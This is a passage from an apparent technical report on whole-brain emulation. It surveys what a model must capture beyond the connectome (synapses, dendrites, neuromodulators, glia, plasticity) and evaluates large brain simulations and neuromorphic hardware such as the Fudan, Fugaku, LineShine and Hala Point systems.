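| Glia | Position and shape | Which signals they detect | How they affect neurons |
| Memory inside cells | The molecules that store it, if it is common | Little | How cells write and read it |
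| Plasticity | Perhaps recent changes at each synapse | Which rule a synapse follows | The rules |

### Synaptic strength

When a spike reaches a synapse, each release site may release a vesicle, a tiny packet of neurotransmitter, or fail to. The average response of the receiving neuron is therefore

N × p × q

where N is the number of release sites, p is the probability that a site releases its vesicle, and q is the response to one vesicle. Electron microscopy doesn't measure this product, but it does show how large the synapse is.

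*Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (2021) provides the best evidence that a synapse's size indicates its strength. The researchers recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal cells in slices of mouse cortex, then used electron microscopy to image every apparent contact between them. Strength rose in proportion to size. A connectome that includes synapse sizes therefore holds much more information about strength than one that only counts synapses.

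That result applies to one kind of connection, and synapses of the same size can differ a great deal inside. *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* (Karlocai, Heredi and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the mouse hippocampus, the amount of Munc13-1, a protein that prepares vesicles for release, varies threefold between release areas of identical size. According to *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming*, release probability varies a hundredfold across synapses.

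Two synapses with the same average strength can respond differently to a second spike if their release probabilities differ. Suppose one has ten release sites, each with a release probability of 0.1, and another has two, each with a probability of 0.5. Each synapse releases one vesicle on average at the first spike. If a second spike arrives before either has replaced its used vesicles, the first synapse has nine left on average and releases 0.9 of a vesicle, while the second has one left and releases 0.5. A model that included only average strength would predict the same second response for both synapses and be wrong about at least one.

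Some of this variation depends on cell type. *Different states of synaptic vesicle priming explain target cell type–dependent differences* (Aldahabi, Neher and Nusser, 2024) describes two terminals of the same axon, only a few thousandths of a millimetre apart, whose release probabilities differ tenfold depending on the type of neuron each one contacts. A wiring map shows which neuron each terminal contacts, so a model could use the typical probability for that pair of cell types. To capture differences between synapses that connect the same two cell types, the scan would also have to measure proteins such as Munc13-1, and expansion microscopy might make this possible.

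Wiring maps also include silent synapses, which lack the receptors that respond when the receiving neuron is at rest. *Distinct transmission sites within a synapse for strengthening and homeostasis* assumes in its simulations of mouse cortex that about half the synapses in one pathway are silent at 16 days of age and a fifth at 30 days. A model that estimated these synapses' strength from their size would make them stronger than they are in the living brain, where they barely work. Labelling the receptors would show which synapses lack them.

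The measurements may not need to be very precise. Synapses spontaneously change size so much that *Glutamatergic Dysfunction and Synaptic Ultrastructural Alterations in Schizophrenia and Autism Spectrum Disorder* describes the changes as a challenge to the idea that individual synapses are stable memory traces. People keep their memories despite these changes, so an emulation should tolerate random errors of a similar size. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If a model made every inhibitory synapse 20% too weak, activity could spread out of control.

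### Dendrites and ion channels

In a pyramidal cell, unlike in a point neuron, inputs that arrive close together on one branch can reinforce each other. This happens largely because NMDA receptors pass more current once the voltage around them has risen.

Beniaguev (2023), in *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers*, measured how much this complicates a neuron's behaviour. He and his colleagues simulated a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex in a detailed compartment model, then trained artificial neural networks to predict from its input spikes whether it would fire in each millisecond. Accurate prediction required five to eight layers. When the team removed the cell's NMDA receptors, it required only one hidden layer, and for an integrate-and-fire point neuron, only a single hidden unit.

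The number of layers in this result partly reflects the kind of network the team chose, although people often cite it as showing that each cortical neuron is equivalent to a deep network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) matched the same simulated cell with a model whose internal states fade over time, as a neuron's voltage does. The new model needed about 53,000 parameters to predict spikes well, compared with about 10 million for the earlier network, and a version that first summed neighbouring synapses into branches needed about 8,000. The new model was still far more complicated than a point neuron. It worked best with about 20 internal states, whereas a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one, and its predictions became much worse without a nonlinear step for combining inputs.

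The difference in parameters affects how much computing power is needed. If each parameter takes about two operations every millisecond, simulating the cortex's 16 billion neurons with 10 million parameters each would take 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. With 8,000 parameters each, it would take 2.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, slightly less than the event-driven total for a whole brain of five-compartment neurons. However, the simulated cell had only 1,278 inputs, and a real one has several times as many.

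Both teams compared one model with another, so their results don't show how much living brains rely on dendritic computation, though experiments do show that dendrites can perform it. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes dendritic spikes that are largest when the input just reaches the threshold and shrink as it gets stronger. These spikes let a branch respond to either of two inputs alone but not to both together, which a point neuron cannot do.

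This evidence is a reason to prefer compartment models to point neurons. It doesn't call for detail beyond the synapse level, because the cell that Beniaguev's networks copied was itself a compartment model. The scan doesn't show the ion channels in the dendrites, but Beniaguev notes that a species seems to have only several hundred types of neuron, few enough for researchers to catalogue the channels of each.

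Knowing the average channel densities for each cell type might not be enough. Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University studies a circuit of about 30 neurons that controls stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters. The same neuron in two animals can differ severalfold in the amount of a given channel and still behave alike, because other channels compensate. In 2002 Jorge Golowasch, Marder and colleagues averaged the channel densities of model neurons that behaved alike, and found that a model neuron with those average densities behaved differently. Modellers would therefore need either to know how channels vary together within each cell type or to let each model neuron adjust its own channels until it reached a normal level of activity, as living neurons appear to do.

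### Electrical synapses

Electrical synapses are easy to model because the current through one is roughly proportional to the voltage difference between the two cells. But they are hard to find, and most large electron-microscope maps miss them. The wiring map of the worm *C. elegans* is an exception, as *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* explains, because it includes both electrical synapses (gap junctions) and chemical ones.

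Mice genetically altered to lack connexin-36, the main protein in electrical synapses, give some idea of what a model would lose by leaving these synapses out. The mice survive and can do most of what ordinary mice do, but inhibitory neurons in their cortex fire less synchronously, and signals from the rods, the eye's receptors for dim light, mostly fail to get through the retina. The risk for an emulation is probably greater than these effects suggest, because the mice grew up without the protein and their brains had time to compensate, whereas an emulation would abruptly lose connections that the scanned brain had relied on.

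In the cortex, electrical synapses mostly join nearby inhibitory neurons of the same type. If a scan couldn't show them, modellers could therefore place them by rule, at the density found in experiments for each cell type. Whether this would be good enough depends on how much the strengths of individual electrical synapses matter. Activity can change those strengths, so some might reflect what a particular brain has learned.

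### Neuromodulators and neuropeptides

The stomach circuit that Marder studied is the classic example of one wiring diagram producing many patterns of activity. Researchers have known its connections for decades. When they bathe it in different neuromodulators, its neurons produce different rhythms, and some neurons switch from one rhythm to another. Cutting the nerve that supplies its natural modulators slows or stops the main rhythm. Someone with only the wiring diagram couldn't tell which rhythm the circuit was producing, or whether it was active at all.

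*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues, 2023) maps possible signalling by neuropeptides across the worm's whole nervous system. Neuropeptides are small protein-like molecules that neurons release, and they can drift to cells that the releasing neuron doesn't touch. The paper counts two neurons as connected if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a receptor for it, and the peptide could plausibly travel between them.

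Researchers matched peptides to receptors using laboratory tests of more than 55,000 combinations, and kept 92 pairings at the level of genes. Even under a strict limit on how far peptides travel, the peptide network contained 34% of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5% for chemical synapses. Only about 5% of the neuron pairs with a peptide connection also had a synaptic one. One type of neuron, CAN, has many peptide connections but no chemical synapses.

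These possible signals have not been measured, and the presence of a peptide in one neuron and its receptor in another doesn't show that the first ever releases enough to affect the second. Stimulation experiments in living worms have confirmed that some signals travel outside synapses, but they haven't shown that a third of all possible connections matter.

The researchers made the map by combining standard anatomical maps with data on which genes each type of neuron uses, so they didn't have to measure peptides in the worm whose wiring they used. This is encouraging for emulation because, if the method works in mammals, a scan that identified every cell's type would also show which modulators each cell can release and detect. Dopamine, serotonin and other monoamines may be simpler still. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) found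 that a few hub neurons in the worm broadcast monoamines to many others.

Some of the chemistry will differ between people, such as the number of receptors in each brain region. Recording this would take little storage. A human brain has about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so 300 chemical measurements in each one, at 4 bytes per measurement, would take

1.2 million × 300 × 4 bytes ≈ 1.4 gigabytes.

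Measuring every tenth of a millimetre would raise this to 1.4 terabytes, still about a thousandth of the wiring file.

Working out what the chemicals do would take far more effort than storing their levels. Worms have about 150 genes for peptide receptors, and Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues say that humans have a similar number. If each receptor could act differently in each of several hundred types of neuron, researchers would have to study tens of thousands of combinations, not counting interactions between modulators. They would need to do this only once, but it would be a large research programme, and scanning more brains would not replace it.

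### Glia

Glia are the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the human brain has roughly as many of them as neurons. Many glia do maintenance, such as supplying energy and clearing away used neurotransmitter. A model can leave most of this out because simulated neurons don't run out of energy.

Some glia also take part in computation. In 2019 Yu Mu, Misha Ahrens and colleagues at Janelia put larval zebrafish in a virtual environment where swimming did not move them forward. The fish struggled for a while and then stopped swimming. During the struggle, neurons that release noradrenaline signalled each failed attempt, and calcium built up in glia called astrocytes until these cells triggered the pause. The fish kept trying when the team disabled the astrocytes and stopped when the team activated them artificially.

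A model with only neurons would get this behaviour wrong. But the astrocytes added up failures over many seconds and affected a large part of the brain at once, so modellers could represent them with far fewer and slower variables than they need for neurons. Scans already show where glia are, but researchers lack an account of when glia change neural activity and by how much.

Animal experiments may not supply all the missing biology, because a rule for glia derived from mice might be wrong for people. In 2013 Maiken Nedergaard, Steven Goldman and colleagues transplanted human glial progenitor cells into newborn mice. The cells developed into astrocytes that kept their larger human form, and the mice learned several tasks faster than mice that had received mouse cells.

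### Memory inside cells

Most neuroscientists think the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its synapses and wiring, and some experiments support this directly. In 2015 Akiko Hayashi-Takagi, Haruo Kasai and colleagues gave mice a light-sensitive protein that collected at recently strengthened synapses. After the mice had learned to run on a rotating rod, the researchers used light to shrink those synapses, and the mice lost much of the skill. The mice kept the skill when the researchers instead shrank synapses that a different task had strengthened.

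Other experiments suggest that cells also store information internally. In 2014 Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues studied Purkinje cells, the large output neurons of the cerebellar cortex, in ferrets. They repeatedly stimulated one set of inputs to a cell and then another after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at the right moment after the first stimulus. It still did so when a drug blocked inhibition from neighbouring neurons, which suggests that the cell stored the delay internally rather than receiving the timing from a circuit.

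A 2018 experiment by David Glanzman's group received more publicity but is weaker evidence. The group gave sea slugs electric shocks, which made a defensive reflex last longer. When the group injected RNA from these slugs into unshocked ones, the reflex lasted longer in them too. The change was a general rise in sensitivity, closer to a change of mood than to the memory of an event, so it doesn't show that RNA could store someone's knowledge of French.

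Even if every neuron stored 100 numbers internally, the emulation would need only

86 billion × 100 × 4 bytes ≈ 34 terabytes

of extra memory, about 1% of the 2.7 petabytes for synapses. The scan would be the harder part. Researchers would have to discover which molecules carry the information, preserve them when the person dies, and measure them in every cell. If the information lay in thousands of molecular states at every synapse, the requirements would be far greater, but nobody has shown that memory works this way.

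### Evidence from cooling

Long-term memories survive when brain activity stops. During some operations on the aorta, surgeons cool the patient to about 18 °C and stop the circulation, often for 20 or 30 minutes. At that temperature, electrodes on the scalp typically detect no brain activity. Patients usually wake with their personalities and long-term memories intact.

Scalp electrodes can miss scattered firing by individual neurons, so these operations don't prove that the brain was completely silent. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco ruled out such firing in worms. They trained young worms to recognise a smell, cooled them in liquid nitrogen to temperatures at which no neuron can fire, and revived them. The worms still remembered the smell.

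A scan therefore doesn't need to record the voltages and spikes present at the moment of death in order to capture long-term memories. Very recent experiences may be an exception. People with concussion often forget the minutes before the injury, perhaps because their brains had not yet stored those memories in a lasting form.

Cooling cannot show which lasting structure stores a memory, because it preserves the molecules inside cells along with the synapses. It also provides little evidence about how accurately a model must reproduce the brain's dynamics. A rewarmed brain still has all its ion channels, receptors and modulators, which restart its normal activity, whereas an emulation has only the mechanisms that its builders include. An emulation with the right wiring but the wrong dynamics might stay silent or go into something like a seizure.

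### Learning and fixed synapses

An emulation with fixed synapses could still answer questions, recall old memories and reason for a short time. Activity that circulates among neurons can hold a telephone number for several seconds, and short-term changes at synapses can last a little longer. Once both had faded, the emulation would not remember the conversation.

The closest human case to an emulation without plasticity is Henry Molaison, who lost most of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation in 1953. He could hold a conversation but forgot it soon afterwards. He could still learn new motor skills, which such an emulation couldn't do. The emulation's owners could restart it repeatedly from the same state to ask short questions, but it couldn't carry out a research project that depended on what it had discovered the day before.

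Adding plasticity requires rules for how each synapse changes, but a connectome shows each synapse at only one moment. Researchers have to derive the rules from experiments, usually on a few cells at a time, and the results depend on the conditions. *Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons* notes that calcium concentration and temperature both affect synaptic plasticity, and that the fluid around the human brain can contain as little as 1.2 millimolar calcium. Many experiments on brain slices have used about twice that. In 2020 Yanis Inglebert, Dominique Debanne and colleagues found that a standard pattern of paired spikes strengthened synapses at high calcium but not at concentrations close to those in a living brain.

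Different synapses also follow different rules for changing strength. A common rule, based on spike timing, works over tens of milliseconds. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues reported that a single long electrical event in a hippocampal neuron can strengthen inputs that were active several seconds earlier or later, a window about a hundred times as long. Neuromodulators can alter a rule's effect or switch the rule off. Other changes take days or longer, but slice experiments usually last only hours.

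Errors in plasticity rules are worse than errors in fixed properties because they accumulate. If a rule strengthened synapses by an extra 1% every hour, they would be about 27% too strong after a day and more than five times their correct strength after a week. Living neurons counteract such drift by weakening all their synapses when they become too active. An emulation would need to reproduce this mechanism, including its speed and limits, without erasing what the synapses have learned.

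The rules are probably much the same in every healthy human brain, because people share the genes that produce them. If so, researchers could learn them once for each type of connection. Some of the information the rules act on may still differ from person to person. A recently active synapse can carry temporary molecular marks that determine whether a change will last. A scan that missed these marks would probably lose some recent learning. Missing them would affect older memories much less.

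### Noise, cell loss and drugs

Brains keep working despite unreliable synapses and the loss of neurons. At many synapses, most spikes release no transmitter. People lose about a tenth of their neocortical neurons between the ages of 20 and 90, yet most remain recognisably themselves. Requiring an emulation to match every neuron exactly would therefore demand more precision than brains themselves maintain.

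Parkinson's disease shows both this tolerance and its limits. The disease kills neurons that release dopamine, and people often notice no trouble with movement until a large share of those neurons have died. After that, the loss of this one modulator can leave someone barely able to move. The drug levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, relieves many of the symptoms, although it doesn't restore the exact timing of dopamine release. For some functions, then, getting a modulator's level roughly right may matter more in a model than timing each release correctly.

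Coffee and antidepressants change signalling across much of the brain, but people who take them can still do their jobs. A general anaesthetic acts on only a few types of receptor and channel, yet it makes a person completely unresponsive without changing the wiring. A model could therefore still work with small errors in many places, but not with large errors in a few important receptors.

Natural damage is also an imperfect guide to modelling errors. Cell loss in ageing is gradual and scattered, and the surviving neurons adjust to it. A modelling error would affect every neuron of a given type from the start, and the emulation could adjust only if its plasticity rules were right.

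### Mandelbaum's argument

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum uses drugs, hormones and neuromodulators in a broader case against optimism about emulation. Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues as follows:

1. Emulation seems more achievable than other routes to superintelligence because its builders wouldn't need to understand the whole brain. They could copy the connectome and run it.
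2. The connectome leaves out neuromodulators and hormones, and these affect mood, aggression, motivation and other psychological states.
3. The properties that matter must therefore lie at least partly below the level of neurons and their connections.
4. The lower that level is, the more researchers have to know and record. If they needed to copy every molecule, emulation would be infeasible for a very long time.

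The second step is correct, and the experiments on crabs and worms support it. He says that wiring maps leave out electrical connections, which is a slight overstatement because the worm's map includes them. He also cites the Human Connectome Project as a sign that connectomics is well under way, but that project uses MRI to map large bundles of fibres, not synapses.

Few advocates of emulation hold the view he refutes. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replies that every discussion of emulation he has seen in more than three decades considered how much structure inside neurons a model would need, and that most participants expected the pattern of connections to be insufficient. Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail, which include ion channels and transmitter concentrations, support his account.

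The fourth step is the weakest. Something can matter to psychology without modellers having to measure every molecule. Testosterone reaches the brain through the blood, so a model could represent its level with one or a few numbers and a list of the cells that respond to it. Mandelbaum moves from the claim that emulation needs more than the connectome to the possibility that it needs molecule-by-molecule copying, without considering how much modellers could infer from cell type. His point about understanding is stronger. Modellers would have to learn what each modulator does to each type of neuron, so emulation requires much more neuroscience than the phrase "copy the connectome" suggests.

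Mandelbaum describes a biological theory, which he doesn't claim is true, according to which consciousness depends on the brain's particular hardware. Its supporters cite an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can report three or four letters from whichever row the experimenter then points to, but only three or four in total if asked for all twelve. Supporters conclude that people consciously see more than they can report, so consciousness can't simply be the availability of information for reports and decisions.

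Mandelbaum suggests that wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. If an emulation had no feelings, it might have no desires, and without desires, perhaps no beliefs. In that case, it would do nothing by itself, and a billion copies would not help anyone reach superintelligence.

Hanson answers that an emulation by definition responds to inputs as the original person would, so employers could instruct and motivate it as they would the person, whether or not it felt anything. A reader of Overcoming Bias who had studied under Mandelbaum objected that this misses Mandelbaum's point, which the reader took to be that a copy of the connectome alone would behave differently from the person, for instance by being sluggish where the person was energetic. But the reader still thought Mandelbaum's argument probably fails.

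A model without neuromodulators might behave this way, as the reader says, but the missing chemistry would then explain the sluggishness, and modellers could add it. Suppose a model included everything that affects when neurons fire. Mandelbaum assumes, for the sake of argument, that mental events are physical and that a computer could calculate all neural events. On those assumptions, the model would send the same commands to its muscles as the brain would. It would get up, look for food and work for a reward, even if it felt nothing. The argument about desire therefore doesn't show that an accurate emulation would be idle, although the biological theory, if true, would still matter to anyone who hoped to survive as an emulation.

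## Large brain simulations and neuromorphic computers built so far

A network can have as many neurons as a human brain and still lack most of what an emulation needs. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 100 billion neurons and almost a quadrillion synapses on 27 ordinary processors. One second of activity took 50 days to compute. The synapses did not fit in memory, so his program regenerated them as needed.

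Later simulations run far faster, and their wiring follows real anatomy more closely. But there is no complete connectome of any mammal, so modellers still fill in individual connections by rule or at random.

### The Fudan model

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have simulated 86 billion leaky integrate-and-fire point neurons on 14,012 GPUs (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). The wiring comes from brain scans of the paper's corresponding author, Jianfeng Feng. The team divided his brain into about 24,000 cubes, each 3 millimetres wide, and gave each cube neurons in proportion to its grey matter. Diffusion MRI, which detects how water moves along bundles of axons, supplied the probability of a connection between any two cubes. The computer then drew individual synapses at random. Diffusion MRI can't show which way signals travel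 along a bundle or whether the connections excite or inhibit, so the team assumed that all long-range connections excite.

The model's stated total is 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 560 per neuron, but this may be double the real number. Neurons outside the cerebellum receive 1,000 connections each and those inside it receive 100, which adds up to 23.9 trillion. The stated total probably counts each connection twice, because each one acts on both a fast and a slow type of receptor.

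Simulating one second of brain activity takes 65 seconds if neurons fire 7 times a second on average, and 119 seconds if they fire 30 times a second. Quadrupling the firing rate less than doubles the time, which means much of the computation, such as updating every neuron's voltage, must be independent of the spikes.

The GPUs have 224 terabytes of memory between them, less than 5 bytes per synapse. According to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Fudan's software doesn't store information about individual synapses, which an emulation would have to do.

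The Fudan team checked the arithmetic by inserting a small test network into the large one and also running it separately on ordinary processors. The test network's neurons fired at the same times in both runs. The 1-millisecond time step caused larger errors. Shortening it a thousandfold changed the voltages by about 5% over one simulated second, and the error grows in longer runs.

### Comparing the Fudan model with a living brain

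The team also compared the model with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. Throughout the recording, a program adjusted the strengths of the model's synapses to make the predicted fMRI signal follow the real one. With the person at rest, the average correlation between the two signals reached 0.93. This figure therefore measures how well the program could fit the model to a signal already recorded, which is much easier than predicting a new one.

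In a second, more demanding experiment, one of the authors lay in the scanner and rated how pleasant 30 pictures were. The team fed the model an input estimated from the activity of that person's visual cortex, then let the signals spread through the rest of the network. The correlation between the model's activity and the real brain's averaged 0.53, ranging from 0.35 in the brainstem to 0.79 in the cerebellum. The team also predicted the person's ratings from the model's activity, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.575 with the actual ratings.

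This shows that wiring estimated from MRI carries some information about how activity spreads between regions. It is weaker evidence that the simulated neurons evaluated the pictures, because the input already included the visual cortex's response to each picture. A simple statistical model of how visual cortex affects other regions might predict the ratings just as well, and comparing it with the simulation would show how much the 86 billion neurons contribute to the prediction.

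There is good reason to suspect that they contribute little. The team fitted the synaptic strengths using a smaller model with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, and found that larger versions produced almost the same fMRI signals. If a model with 1/430 as many neurons matches the data equally well, the match can't show that the larger model's details are right. Each fMRI reading covers 0.8 seconds of activity in a cube that holds about 834,000 cortical neurons. At 7 spikes a second, those neurons fire 4.7 million times between readings, and countless patterns of spikes would give the same reading.

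### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

A 2025 simulation of the mouse cortex has far fewer neurons but models each one in much more detail. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo announced the project, a collaboration with the Allen Institute in Seattle and other institutions. The simulation has about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 brain regions. The neurons are compartment models, according to the Allen Institute's *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations Is Changing How We Study the Brain*.

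The simulation ran on 145,728 nodes of the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku and reportedly took about 32 seconds to compute each second of activity. Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.3 petaFLOP/s, about 1.5% of those nodes' theoretical peak.

The modellers drew on the Allen Institute's catalogues of cell types and its maps of pathways between regions. The maps are much better than an MRI scan, since researchers made them by injecting tracers into living mice and following the labelled axons under a microscope, but they don't show which individual neurons connect. The model also averages about 2,900 synapses per neuron, well below most estimates for a mammalian cortex, and covers only about an eighth of the neurons in a mouse's brain. Anton Arkhipov, who worked on it at the Allen Institute, calls it "a technical milestone" in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Brain simulation*,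 which is fair, since the run showed that such detailed neurons can work together on this scale.

### Simulations on exascale machines

An exascale computer can perform at least 10¹⁸ operations a second. TOP500 (2026), the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, listed five of them in June 2026, with China's LineShine first and Germany's JUPITER fifth.

Feng and colleagues' model on LineShine closely resembles Fudan's but has about twice as many synapses. The team left out plasticity because they thought there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters across a whole brain.

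The team ran the model in a normal and an epileptic state and plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons from the part of the cortex that handles touch. In the epileptic version, the excitatory neurons fired in more irregular clusters. The team describes this difference in words but doesn't measure how closely either version resembles recordings from people. They also acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match fMRI signals well.

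The simulation used only about 1% of LineShine's peak speed. The whole machine reaches only 0.8% of its peak on HPCG, a standard benchmark for work that involves moving a lot of data, so the simulation's low figure doesn't mean the program was badly written.

The simulation also used far more power than a human brain does. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) gives the whole machine's power as 42 megawatts, and the nodes that ran the brain model would account for about 34 megawatts of that. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.

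JUPITER may become the first machine to run a network the size of the human cortex while storing every synapse individually. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* estimates that it could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The largest network run for that paper had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses, on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The JUPITER figures are an extrapolation, although Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, describes them as something the team had already demonstrated.

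Even if the run succeeds, 100 trillion connections would be less than a third of the paper's estimate for the human cortex, which is about 350 trillion. The test network was also completely random, and the software can't yet efficiently load a large measured connectome from a file, which an emulation would need to do. The paper leaves that feature to future work.

### The largest runs compared

*Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier simulations by other groups. The largest were a human-sized cerebellum, simulated on Japan's K computer, and a network that IBM ran to test the design of a neuromorphic chip. The table adds the newer runs, including a model of 32 visual areas of the macaque cortex, which comes from the same paper as the JUPITER estimate.

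| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring | Hardware | Times slower than real time | Emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM test network | 65 billion, point | 16 trillion | Macaque anatomy | Blue Gene/Q supercomputer | 388 | No: connections between regions only |
| Human-sized cerebellum | 68 billion, point | Not listed | General anatomy | K computer, 82,944 nodes | 416 | No: one part of the brain, with generic wiring |
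| Fudan human brain | 86 billion, point | 47.8 trillion | MRI of one person | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 | No: individual synapses drawn at random |
| Macaque visual areas | 4.1 million, point | 24 billion | Anatomical data | 32 GPUs | 15 | No: a square millimetre of each area |
| Mouse cortex | 9 million, compartment | 26 billion | Cell types and tracer maps | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | About 32 | No: cortex only, with estimated wiring |
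| LineShine human brain | 86 billion, point | 100 trillion | MRI | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | Not reported | No: individual synapses drawn at random |

None of these meets Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation, because none has an accurate synapse-level connectome. Shiu and colleagues' fruit fly model is far smaller but comes much closer, because its wiring is based on a real fly's connectome.

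A successful large run shows that a computer can solve a given set of equations for that many neurons and synapses, but not that the parameters in those equations are right, because the computer would do the same work with the wrong ones. For example, the LineShine model would run just as fast if the targets of all its synapses were swapped at random, as long as the amount of data traffic stayed the same. Thomas Nowotny, a brain modeller at the University of Sussex whom Tangermann quotes, likewise distinguishes simulations the size of a brain from simulations of the brain.

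Speed does affect accuracy indirectly, because modellers have to run a model many times to fit it to data. At 65 times slower than real time, simulating ten minutes of activity for each of 1,000 parameter settings would take 451 days. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) argues that this slowness makes large spiking models poorly suited to repeated parameter sweeps and to fitting individual people. Faster hardware would help if there were recordings good enough to distinguish better settings from worse ones.

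### How neuromorphic hardware works

A conventional computer keeps most of its data in memory chips separate from its processor. To handle a spike, the processor fetches the data for each affected synapse, does a few operations on it and often sends the result back. Moving the data takes far more energy than the arithmetic. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University estimated that reading 64 bits from a separate memory chip took 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading them from a small memory beside the processor took about 10. Adding two 32-bit numbers took about 1 picojoule.

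Neuromorphic chips divide the work among many small cores, each with its own memory. A core stores the state of its neurons and the synapses they receive, so most of the data stays there. If each of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses received one spike a second and each spike required reading 64 bits, the reads would use 220 to 440 kilowatts with separate memory and 1.7 kilowatts with local memory, based on Horowitz's figures. Newer chips use less energy for both, but the gap between them is still large.

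The other saving comes from communicating only when a neuron fires. A core sends a short message with the neuron's address, and the cores that receive it look up the affected synapses. A neuron that fires once a second, simulated at 1,000 time steps a second, sends nothing in 99.9% of steps. Event-driven software on an ordinary computer skips much of the same work, but it still has to fetch scattered data from distant memory when spikes arrive.

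The saving therefore depends on how active the network is. If every neuron fired at every step, a neuromorphic chip would send a great many small messages, and a GPU that processed the whole network in large blocks would probably do better.

### Announced capacity and work shown

Intel's Loihi 2 chip, released in 2021, can simulate up to a million neurons. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, combines 1,152 of these chips in a box the size of a microwave oven and uses at most 2,600 watts.

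Each chip in SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, has about 150 small general-purpose processors, so researchers can program almost any neuron model. It stores synapses in an attached memory chip as well as in the cores. DeepSouth, at Western Sydney University, uses commercially available reconfigurable chips. China's Darwin machines use chips designed at Zhejiang University.

| Machine | Announced capacity | Work shown |
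|---|---|---|
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | Intel's own speed and efficiency tests |
| SpiNNaker2 | Over 10 billion neurons in the largest version on offer | Smaller machines delivered; a small language model on one chip |
| DeepSouth | 228 trillion synaptic operations a second | The announcement gave a rated speed, not a completed brain model |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion neurons, over 100 billion synapses | The university's own report of running an AI model and animal brain models of several sizes |

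Neuron counts are a poor guide to what these machines can do. Darwin Monkey, announced in 2025, gets its name from a comparison with the macaque, but a macaque's brain has about 6 billion neurons, and the machine has room for only about 50 synapses per neuron. DeepSouth's operators compare its speed with the human brain's. The comparison is reasonable for speed, since 170 trillion synapses that each received 1.3 spikes a second would generate about 228 trillion operations a second. But a machine can process that many events without being able to store that many different synapses.

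The best-measured comparison between neuromorphic and conventional hardware uses a standard model of a square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. In 2019 Oliver Rhodes, Steve Furber and colleagues at Manchester ran it in real time on the original SpiNNaker, which no conventional computer had yet done. Within about two years Anno Kurth, Markus Diesmann and colleagues at Jülich ran it faster than real time on an ordinary server, using comparable energy per synaptic event. SpiNNaker's chips were much older than the server's, so the result shows that an advantage in design can disappear if conventional chips improve faster, not that the neuromorphic design was worse.

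### A measured connectome on neuromorphic chips

In 2025 Felix Wang, James Aimone and colleagues at Sandia put the connectome of a whole fruit fly brain, with about 50 million synapses, on 12 Loihi 2 chips. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than one on conventional hardware, especially when few neurons were active. This is the strongest evidence that neuromorphic chips are well suited to simulating real brain wiring.

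It also shows how much memory such wiring needs. The 12 chips held about 4 million synapses each, although Intel gives the maximum as 120 million. Hala Point's cores have about 27 gigabytes of memory in total, which leaves less than 2 bits for each of its advertised 128 billion synapses. That might be enough for the regular layers of an AI network, where a synapse's position in a table shows which neurons it connects. A brain's wiring is irregular, so each synapse needs an address, which takes 37 bits for a human brain.

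At the density of the fly model, a human connectome would need

170 trillion ÷ 4.2 million ≈ 40 million chips,

or about 35,000 machines like Hala Point. At their maximum power, they would use about 92 megawatts. About 17,000 H100s would have enough memory for the same fixed synapses, and they would use about 12 megawatts.

Neuromorphic chips ease the limit on memory bandwidth but worsen the limit on capacity. Intel says Hala Point can read 16 petabytes a second from its memory, nearly 5,000 times as much as an H100, so bandwidth would hardly be a problem. But it holds only about a third as much data as one H100, because memory built into a processor takes up far more silicon per bit than memory on a separate chip. An emulation on such chips might run many times faster than a living brain, but it would need an enormous number of them.

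With 2 gigabytes of attached memory per chip, about 680,000 SpiNNaker2 chips could hold the fixed synapses of a human brain, but reading from attached memory gives up some of the energy saving. Stacking denser kinds of memory directly on the cores might avoid this trade-off. Lu and colleagues note that a brain's uneven long-range connections are also hard to divide among chips, a problem that faster memory doesn't solve.

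### Ordinary AI tasks

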